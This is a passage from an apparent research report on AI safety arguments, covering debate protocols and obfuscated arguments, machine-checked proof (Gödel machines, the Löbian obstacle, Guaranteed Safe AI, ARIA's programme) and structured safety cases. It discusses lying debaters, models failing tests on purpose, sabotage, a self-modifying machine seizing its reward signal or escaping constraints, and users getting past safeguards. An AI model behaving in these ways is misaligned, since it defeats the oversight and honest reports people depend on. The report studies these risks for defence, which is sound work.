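An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, supports the claim. The analogy replaces the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the question. This judge can solve problems in the class P by itself. If an agent gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can check solutions to problems in the larger class NP. Each further round of reply and counter-reply lets it solve harder problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with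 the size of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. There are 168 primes below 1,000, of which 95 are below 500. If Alice claims there are 170, with 95 in the lower half, her figure for the upper half must be 75, which is wrong, so Bob challenges it. Alice splits that range and gives a figure for each part, Bob again picks a false one, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

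The theorem is correct, but the steps from it to real models are informal, and Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only". The theorem assumes we can choose a suitable judge for each problem, whereas a developer has to use people, who may refuse to give up a false belief or fail to follow a long debate. The paper suggests that debate works once judges are good enough, and leaves it to experiments to find out whether humans are.

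The theorem also assumes optimal play, which no trained system achieves. Irving and colleagues hope that agents close to optimal would also be honest, but concede that this is "far from a solid argument". They describe how training could cycle between honesty and lying. Both agents become honest and lose the skill of exposing lies because they no longer need it, and then one starts lying again and wins. After training, developers can also let the model answer without a debate, so someone has to argue that it will still be honest without an opponent to contradict it.

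The paper's experiment tests only a small part of this. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and the judge, a neural network, saw only six of the image's pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the judge was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them, and the liar had to commit to its false answer in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. This is a good result for honesty, but the liar could not fake a pixel, whereas human debaters can say whatever they like.

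### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges. The dishonest side found many tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, they made it hard for a debater to change the meaning of an ambiguous statement later by letting the opponent question a saved copy of that debater, which did not know how the debate had gone since.

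They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know there is a mistake but neither can find it. For example, the 617-digit number RSA-2048 certainly has smaller prime factors, since fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can deny this by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false, but reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do in a practical amount of time.

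In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always choose the false half because the theorem assumes he has unlimited computing power. With limited computing power, he has to guess which half is false. If an argument branches in two at each of 20 levels, it ends in about a million steps, and if only one of them is faulty, a random path has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it. The judge can't tell such an argument from a sound one, because every step anyone checks turns out to be correct.

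Barnes and Christiano note that Irving and others had raised the general problem years before. The new finding was that people could easily create it in ordinary language. A dishonest debater picks a plausible sub-claim that would support the answer and has about an even chance of being true, then defends it with another sub-claim of the same kind, and so on. Before long the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything. The researchers could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, including problems about icebergs and a ball on a string. Honest arguments about the same problems were also long, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict.

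This criticism left the theorem intact but undermined the analogy, because lying can be easier than refuting a lie when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano called their earlier hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that only many mistakes would make them wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them.

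### The prover-estimator repair

Requiring the debaters to write out every step may be impractical. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the version of a computation that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) describe a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question that a person can answer. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

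Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero and each sub-claim a probability of 90%, which is consistent because he is sure that one of the ten is false. If Alice picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

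A sound argument must also be able to win, which requires two assumptions. The first is that some available prover can correctly answer every sub-claim. The second is that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each sub-claim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and we accept the majority verdict. Reversing that verdict would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, ρ is 10.

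The main theorem has two halves. If both assumptions hold and the debate has *d* levels below the original question, an honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. In the other half, neither assumption is needed. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is correct) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a margin of error that Bob can reduce by doing more computing. Honesty therefore pays better than lying as long as η is small enough. Suppose ρ is 4, *d* is 3 and Alice lies on a tenth of the questions. Honesty guarantees her 1/256, and lying brings at most 0.9/256 + η, so η must be less than about 0.0004.

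Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's only if *q*, the number of sub-claims at each level, is a small constant. Their upper bound on his effort grows in proportion to 1/η² and to 2^(3*q*), and the second factor is about a billion when *q* is 10. Bob might need much less effort in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The repair replaced a general claim about lying with a theorem that has explicit conditions, which critics can now examine one at a time. The most important condition is stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even sound ones. This protects people from obfuscated lies but does not help with the fragile honest arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano, who had already named robust arguments as an exception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain judgments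 all being right. That is reasonable for medical evidence but less comforting for software, where one bad line can be disastrous, though they suggest that a programmer could offer many overlapping tests as evidence so that no single test matters much.

An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it by using the separate probability of each sub-claim. The same mistake could have gone unnoticed indefinitely if the argument had rested on a vague premise about "robust" arguments.

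### Stronger theorems in 2026

The 2025 theorem guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both limitations for the same class of stable problems. Bob may now object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of her argument.

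If Alice falsely claims that two-thirds of 99 papers support her, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie by checking one of the papers she counts in her favour. If she claims exactly 50 of the 99, a single false entry may be enough to change the result, and his chance falls to one in 50. Over three levels of argument, exposing a lie takes on the order of 4³ = 64 attempts in the first case and 125,000 in the second. The full argument contains about 970,000 sub-claims.

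Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can query but not analyse. Barnes and Christiano had said they saw no clever way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. The new result explains much of their difficulty, because new debate rules cannot make an argument's mistakes easy to find when even the best way of breaking it down is fragile. Further progress would require some assumption about how people judge.

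*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of times the judge must consult the transcript grows only logarithmically with the length of the question. For a question a million symbols long, the logarithm is about 20. This saves the judge time but does not make it easier for an honest debater to find a mistake. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether results about PSPACE apply to supervising real models, and argues that the theory should focus on what models can learn.

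### From the theorem to a safety case

Experiments give some support to the informal steps. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), several studies found that both human and AI judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) objects that most of the favourable results come from experiments in which the judge could not see reference material that the debaters could see. Such experiments show that debate can help a judge who knows less than the debaters, but they do not establish that it can help one who reasons less well. The paper adds that a liar can win simply by being more convincing.

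*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to connect these ideas to a claim about a deployed system. It divides a top-level safety claim into smaller claims supported by evidence. Where the smaller claims do not logically imply the larger one, a "side-claim" must explain why they are adequate, the role Toulmin gave to the warrant. The developers must also answer the known defeaters. The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, but it concludes that its overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

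*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes that such a case can move from success in debate to honesty only with additional assumptions about training and deployment. At least five premises remain unproved:

1. Training finds debaters good enough for the theorem to matter. It proves that a capable Bob exists, but a real training run may produce a weak one, and then Alice can score well by lying.
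2. The human answers at the end of a debate are correct. The theorem treats them as the truth, so a prejudice that all the judges share would count as a correct answer.
3. The model stays honest after training. The 2025 guarantee covers questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions, and a deployed model will meet others.
4. The setting can tolerate some wrong answers. One version of the theorem guarantees correct answers with probability above 1 − 5ε, so if ε is 1%, up to 5% may be wrong. This might be acceptable for literature reviews but not for a model that can choose when to sabotage a project.
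5. Honest answers are enough for safety. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* argues that a model can follow the rules honestly and still disclose information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

Better theory about learning could strengthen the first premise and perhaps the third. The second premise is about people, and developers can test it by giving judges questions with known answers. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, so developers would still have to argue that judges who do well on the test questions will also do well on the harder ones.

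## The case for requiring proof

The argument for GOLEM has six premises, and getting from the debate theorem to a safe deployed model requires at least five more. Each premise adds a chance of error, and the case for proof starts from this problem. In a mailing-list comment of September 2005, Yudkowsky wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because "there are no independent sources of failure". He considered this, rather than certainty, the main attraction of proof, since the axioms might be inconsistent for all anyone knows. *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, quotes the comment.

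### Long chains of reasoning

Suppose an informal safety argument has ten steps, all of which must be right, and a careful reader is 95% sure of each. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With 20 steps it is about 36%.

If each of the ten steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are right is between 50% and 95%, whether or not the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the ten 5% chances, and it equals that sum, 50%, if no two errors ever occur together. The upper limit is 95% because the whole chain can't be more reliable than any one step, and it is reached if the errors always occur together. For 20 steps, the upper limit is still 95%, but the lower limit is zero.

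Length adds little risk of error to a machine-checked proof because the checker applies the same few rules at every step. Inconsistent axioms or a serious bug in the checker could undermine a short proof as well as a long one. By contrast, an informal argument with 10,000 independent steps would need a failure rate of about one in 195,000 per step to be 95% reliable overall. The proof's advantage depends on machine checking, because a person who checks a long proof by hand can make a mistake on any line.

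Yudkowsky gave the example of computer processors. No known algorithm could prove a processor design correct on its own within the age of the universe, but people can choose the intermediate results, and a machine can then verify the whole proof. He hoped that an AI with at least the deductive skill of a human mathematician could do the same for changes to its own code.

There are two good replies to the arithmetic. First, steps are often correlated. Three of the inferences in the GOLEM argument depend on the Predictor's accuracy, and someone who takes off 5% for each counts the same doubt three times. Second, separate arguments can support one conclusion. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is. The gain is smaller if they share a premise. If that premise is 90% likely to be true, and each argument still has a 60% chance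 of being sound overall, the chance that at least one is sound is 80%, and further arguments from the same premise could never raise it above 90%.

These replies help most with a single decision. A self-improving system might revise itself a billion times, and to keep the total risk at 1%, the average risk per revision would have to be about one in 100 billion. Nobody can judge a risk that small by reading an argument. In GOLEM, the total risk would be smaller than the sum because one fixed rule selects every new program, which makes the risks correlated. But they are only partly correlated, since the Predictor has to assess a different program each time. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" were the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI.

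### What the proofs would cover

MIRI's staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because the proposed proofs concerned the AI's internal reasoning, not its effects on the world. MIRI also did not expect to verify an entire AGI. One possibility was an agent with several layers of control, in which only the top layer would be simple enough for formal proof.

MIRI summed up its position by saying that an AI somebody has proved correct "might work", while one without a proof "definitely won't work". The post gives good reasons why a proof doesn't guarantee success, since the specification may be wrong and the proof may contain an error. It gives much less support for the claim that an AI without a proof will fail, which is the claim needed to make proof a requirement. The chain-length argument shows that long informal arguments are fragile, but not that every design needs one or that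 a system without a proof will fail.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had already described a system that holds itself to this standard. The program in Schmidhuber (2003), *Gödel Machines*, has two parts. One part deals with the environment, using any ordinary learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a replacement program together with a proof that installing it now would give higher utility than leaving the code alone. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

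*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ *r*(*t*) + *r*(*t*+1) + … + *r*(*T*) | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time *t*, and *T* is the end of the machine's life. E is the average over the ways the environment might respond.

The proof searcher starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards and costs, and whatever is known about the environment. Its proof-building instructions cannot add an incorrect theorem. When it proves the theorem required for a replacement, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the code, including the proof searcher.

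The machine compares installing a new program with keeping its current code, and the value of keeping the current code includes the better programs it might find by continuing to search. Suppose the expected reward is 100 if the machine never changes and 110 if it installs a candidate program. If further searching would probably find something better, raising the expected reward of waiting to 120, the claim it would have to prove about the candidate is false and the machine will not install it. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes the test globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

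In GOLEM, the weakest premise was that the Predictor could recognise dangerous programs. The Gödel machine replaces the Predictor's estimates with theorems, but those theorems depend on axioms about the environment. If the axioms are wrong, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The guarantee also covers utility rather than safety. If the machine could prove that seizing control of its own reward signal would increase its reward, a rewrite that did so would meet the condition for being carried out.

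Schmidhuber also acknowledges that his Gödel machine must pass up every improvement whose value it cannot prove, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited time and memory, it must also pass up improvements whose proofs are too long to find. This is a fairly safe way to fail, because the machine stays as it is, but it might never improve.

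Schmidhuber's later collaborations relaxed the proof requirement. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013), a report he co-wrote, describes a system that learns from experience and reorganises itself without first proving that each change is useful. Its designers do not let it rewrite the part that manages its motivations, because it might then escape their constraints. Schmidhuber also co-wrote the Huxley-Gödel Machine paper, in which Wang and colleagues use estimates and coding benchmarks to choose among self-modifications.

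### The Löbian obstacle

Proof has its own difficulty when one system has to rely on another's proofs. An agent may be able to build a similar or slightly better version of itself, which builds another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this an agent "tiling itself" and raises the question of how the first agent can trust the later ones to keep similar goals.

Suppose agent A acts only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A is considering building B, a faster agent that uses T and follows the same rule. A can't check each of B's actions in advance, because B is useful for finding actions that A has not thought of, so A needs a general argument. The argument is that B will act only if T proves the action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so B's actions will be safe.

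The second step causes the trouble. Here □φ means "T proves φ", where φ is the statement that a particular action is safe. A needs to prove □φ → φ for every action B might take. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So if A could complete its general argument inside T, T would prove that every possible action is safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless as a guide to safety.

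A could avoid this by giving B a weaker formal system that T can prove sound. But B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before, when a self-improving system ought to be able to prove more.

The obstacle is closely related to the condition in Yudkowsky's 2005 comment that the system is consistent. Mathematicians accept the consistency of their standard axioms on informal grounds, such as long use without finding a contradiction. An agent that acts only on proofs in T cannot use such grounds.

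Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for help with research on tiling agents, suggested studying systems whose learning algorithm has a "fixed meta level", because it might be easier to prove or argue that they will behave well. The fixed version of GOLEM has such a level. If a permanent checker approves every new program, the designers can judge T once, from outside, and no agent has to prove that its successor's formal system is sound. The obstacle is therefore most serious for systems that can rewrite everything. Fixed components would avoid it only if they kept control of the system, and Goertzel now doubts that they would.

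MIRI made technical research its priority in 2013 but has since stopped most of it. By the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that a new line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's Agent Foundations team, reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had closed the team. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) describes a shift from technical research to public communication and policy. Former members set up a network to continue the work, but it received relatively little funding, according to a comment on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

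This counts against any plan that depends on solving these problems before someone builds AGI. It doesn't show that informal arguments are good enough, and MIRI's new work aims to prevent the same catastrophe by other means.

### Proof as a defence against an adversary

Yudkowsky worried about mistakes that accumulate by accident. The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro also consider an opponent that deliberately looks for mistakes. An informal argument might be right about 99.99% of situations, but a hostile AGI could search for an exception and bring it about.

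Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful hardware should run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof of compliance with a specification. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to make a virus. The AI would not design it without a proof that the design was safe for people, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a similar proof, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not fly. People would control the specifications. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the checker.

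This division of labour works because proofs are hard to find and easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with length, but a 300-line program can check any proof in standard mathematics in time proportional to the proof's length. It doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote the proof is honest. Tegmark and Omohundro expect neural networks to discover useful algorithms, which are then converted into verifiable code and carried out by other programs. They acknowledge that deploying powerful systems that are generally not neural networks is controversial.

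Their argument that this is the only path to controllable AGI has four steps:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation allowed by the axioms has a proof.
2. Computers have a finite number of states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
3. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find the violation, and will exploit it if the AGI, or the person who controls it, is malicious.
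4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

Steps 1 and 2 are reasonable for a fully described finite machine, because one could in principle check every state. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, and a proof can exist but be too long for anyone to find. The argument therefore shows that a safe system has a proof, but not that a system with no known proof is unsafe. Step 3 also assumes that the attacker can find the flaw, which might be as hard as finding the proof, although the attacker has the advantage of needing only one flaw.

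Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument for making the proof explicit. Without one, people would have to rely on evidence that the infrastructure is safe. A clever adversary can manufacture evidence or manipulate beliefs, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a false theorem. This is a strong reason to use proof wherever a precise specification is available. The protection does not cover the specification or the description of the hardware.

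### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, makes a broader proposal that accepts probabilities as well as strict proofs. A Guaranteed Safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a specification and a verifier. The verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper contrasts this approach with those that rely mainly on tests or on informal arguments from intuition.

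Advocates of requiring proof object to testing mainly because testers can miss problems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Anyone relying on tests also has to assume that conditions in use will be similar to those in the tests.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a driverless car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles. This inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has about a 37% chance of passing the same test. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result might stop being valid if other drivers became more aggressive around driverless cars.

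Advocates of requiring proof also cite bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports relying on theory over trial and error, but bridges became safe without machine-checked proof.

The framework grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one is not equivalent to level 4 on another.

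| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
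| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic combined with learned concepts | Automated search for failures from outside the system |
| 5 | None needed; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
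| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known measure of what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. Level 9 includes ordinary formal proofs that the probability of failure is zero according to the world model. Most testing of current AI systems falls in the lower half of the scale. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that no amount of such testing is enough for the most dangerous systems.

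The proposed tasks range from fairly tractable to extremely ambitious. For an AI that translates a program from one language to another, the specification requires the new program to do the same thing as the original and to have no security flaws of certain kinds. The world model describes the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For an AI doctor, the specification requires precise diagnosis and effective treatment, and the world model has to represent the human body. A proof for the program translator is useful even if nobody ever achieves one for the doctor.

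People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. Suppose a delivery robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and the model allows a pedestrian to move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. The robot must allow for 3 metres of movement by the pedestrian, in addition to its own stopping distance. The guarantee holds whichever way the pedestrian walks, but it fails if they start to run.

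The chain-length problem also affects the world model. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps of the system's operation and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the system will then meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, this is about 92% for a day and about 7% for 30 days. These are lower limits, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. But the guarantee weakens the longer the system runs, even though a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

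Critics doubt that anyone can build good enough world models. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. A careful author can also make them explicit in an informal argument, but formal verification has the further benefit that the verifier can use only the stated assumptions, exactly as written.

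### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, set out the general plan in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

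The programme has since moved away from that goal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said he had stopped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the project because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs, but it does not support their larger claim that society will insist on having proofs.

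In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann concludes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. By then she had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and ARIA had moved the £18 million into tools that help AI agents build mathematical models and formally verified software. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to advanced AI, starting with cybersecurity.

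In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area that contained the programme, into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. ARIA's note on the change states that the area's remit continues in full and that it did not affect active funding. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now has two parts, tools and applications. Under applications, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Dalrymple remains as a technical adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

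Containing an AI agent with verified software is a much narrower task than proving an AGI safe, and much easier to specify. Even so, Ammann expects that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check.

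## The case for structured safety cases

The checking that Ammann expects to leave to people is itself a defeasible argument. Safety engineers have worked with such arguments for decades and write them out as safety cases so that others can look for mistakes.

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose it for the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that developers should be able to explain why such a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do so. Their version has four components: a scope, objectives that define "safe enough", arguments and evidence. They recommend safety cases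 for both companies' own decisions and government regulation.

### A small safety case

Suppose a clinic wants to put an AI symptom checker on its website. The top claim of its safety case is that fewer than 1% of patients with an emergency will leave the site without knowing that they need urgent help. A patient could leave uninformed because the checker missed the emergency or because the patient misunderstood its advice. The two sub-claims are therefore that the checker misses fewer than 0.2% of emergencies and that fewer than 0.5% of patients misunderstand the advice.

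For the first sub-claim, the clinic runs the checker on its records of 3,000 past emergencies, and it misses none. A checker that missed one emergency in 500 would have about a 0.25% chance of catching all 3,000. For the second, 1,000 volunteers read the advice and all understand it.

Two notations are common for setting out such a case. Lee and colleagues use claims-arguments-evidence (CAE), in which an argument is the rule that links a claim to its sub-claims or evidence, much like Toulmin's warrant. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents a case as a diagram, with rectangles for claims, parallelograms for reasoning steps and circles for evidence. The "goals" in GSN are claims, not an AI's goals.

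| CAE | GSN | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | The top claim and the two sub-claims |
| Argument | Strategy | Show that each way of leaving a patient uninformed is rare |
| Evidence | Solution | The test on 3,000 records and the trial with 1,000 volunteers |
| Stated alongside the claim | Context | Adults using the clinic's website in English, with one named version of the model |

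A reviewer now points out that nurses wrote the 3,000 records. Patients will describe their symptoms in their own words and may leave out details a nurse would have noticed. This is an undercutting defeater for the first sub-claim. The clinic could answer it by repeating the test with patients' own descriptions.

A diagram makes a missing step in an argument easier to see, but someone still has to check for it. Feakins and colleagues found a missing step in a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The template supports the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

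### Arguments for frontier models

The clinic knows what an emergency looks like and has thousands of examples. A developer who wants to show that a model will not cause a catastrophe has neither advantage. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the available arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the system might be capable of causing one, but the measures around it would prevent it.
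- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause one despite those measures, but it will behave as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. An inability argument is the simplest, but progress in AI eventually makes its conclusion false. It also needs the premise that the testers drew out the model's full ability. A model may fail a test because the testers did not get its best work out of it or because it failed on purpose, and neither shows that it lacks the ability. A trustworthiness argument has to address Hubinger's worry that a model could pass a check without having the property the check was meant to detect. A deference argument needs a second safety case for the advisers.

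Lee and colleagues explain why developers cannot simply copy a safety case from aviation. Aircraft engineers write a specification first, list the hazards systematically and expect the same input to produce the same output. Once they have shown the design is adequate, the case changes little unless the design changes. Developers of a large model discover many of its abilities after training, and its behaviour can change with the wording of a prompt. They often have no correct answers to test against, so they argue that the system is no worse than whatever people use now. For example, the clinic might show that its checker does as well as its telephone helpline, but this is weak support if nobody established that the helpline was safe.

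### Removing reasons for doubt

More evidence of the same kind may add very little confidence. An observer who has seen only white swans on one lake learns almost nothing about swans elsewhere from seeing another thousand there. Looking in Australia, where black swans live, would be a better test of whether all swans are white. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method called eliminative argumentation on this idea. The writer of a safety case lists the reasons to doubt each part of it, called defeaters, and becomes more confident as evidence removes them.

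They add reasons to doubt the evidence itself as a third kind of defeater, alongside Pollock's two. In the clinic's case, one such reason might be a suspicion that the scoring program counted wrong answers as right.

The method records confidence as the number of defeaters removed out of the number identified. If the clinic has identified four and removed three, its score is 3 out of 4, but this does not mean the claim has a 75% probability of being true. A trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and doubts that nobody has thought of are not counted. If the clinic discovers a fifth defeater, the score falls to 3 out of 5, even though the clinic now understands its system better. The list of defeaters is more useful than the score, because the clinic can use it to decide what to investigate next.

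Assurance 2.0, a method from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, focuses more on the steps between claims. As far as possible, each step should be deductive, so that anyone who accepts the sub-claims must accept the claim. The clinic's case does not yet meet this standard. The two sub-claims allow for 0.2% and 0.5% of patients, which leaves 0.3% for everything else that might go wrong, such as the website crashing. Bloomfield and Rushby would have the author add a side-claim that all the other causes together affect fewer than 0.3% of patients, so that the top claim follows by addition.

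The side-claim is an additional premise, and it doesn't make the clinic any more certain that it has thought of everything. But the doubt is now written down in the document, where a critic can find it, and somebody has to produce evidence about crashes.

The step from a test result to a claim about the world cannot be fully deductive, so the safety case's author asks how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The author also records every defeater, including those that turned out to be mistaken, and explains why any remaining doubt is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. That is a sensible aim, but new information could also overturn the judgement that a case has achieved it.

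### When a second line of evidence helps little

Engineers often support a claim with two separate "legs", such as testing and mathematical verification, in the hope that one will hold if the other fails. Bev Littlewood and David Wright analysed this practice in 2007 with a probabilistic model of a safety system. In one fairly plausible example, the second leg cut doubt about the claim to a third. They also found that adding a second leg can leave people less confident than they were with the first alone, even when the new evidence is entirely favourable.

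A version of the clinic's case shows how this can happen. Suppose the clinic starts out 80% confident that the checker is safe, and thinks there is a separate 10% chance that its scoring program cannot recognise a missed emergency. It plans several large rounds of testing. Even a safe checker makes occasional mistakes, so it has a 50% chance of finishing a round with none recorded, compared with 5% for an unsafe one. If the scoring program is broken, it will record no mistakes in any round.

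After one perfect round, the clinic should be about 94% confident that the checker is safe. Its confidence should fall to 93% after a second perfect round and 89% after a third, because each one increases the probability that the scoring program is broken, in which case the results are not evidence about the checker. With enough perfect rounds, confidence would fall back towards its initial 80%. The clinic would do better to plant some known mistakes in the test. If the scoring program reliably caught them, confidence after the first round would rise to about 98%.

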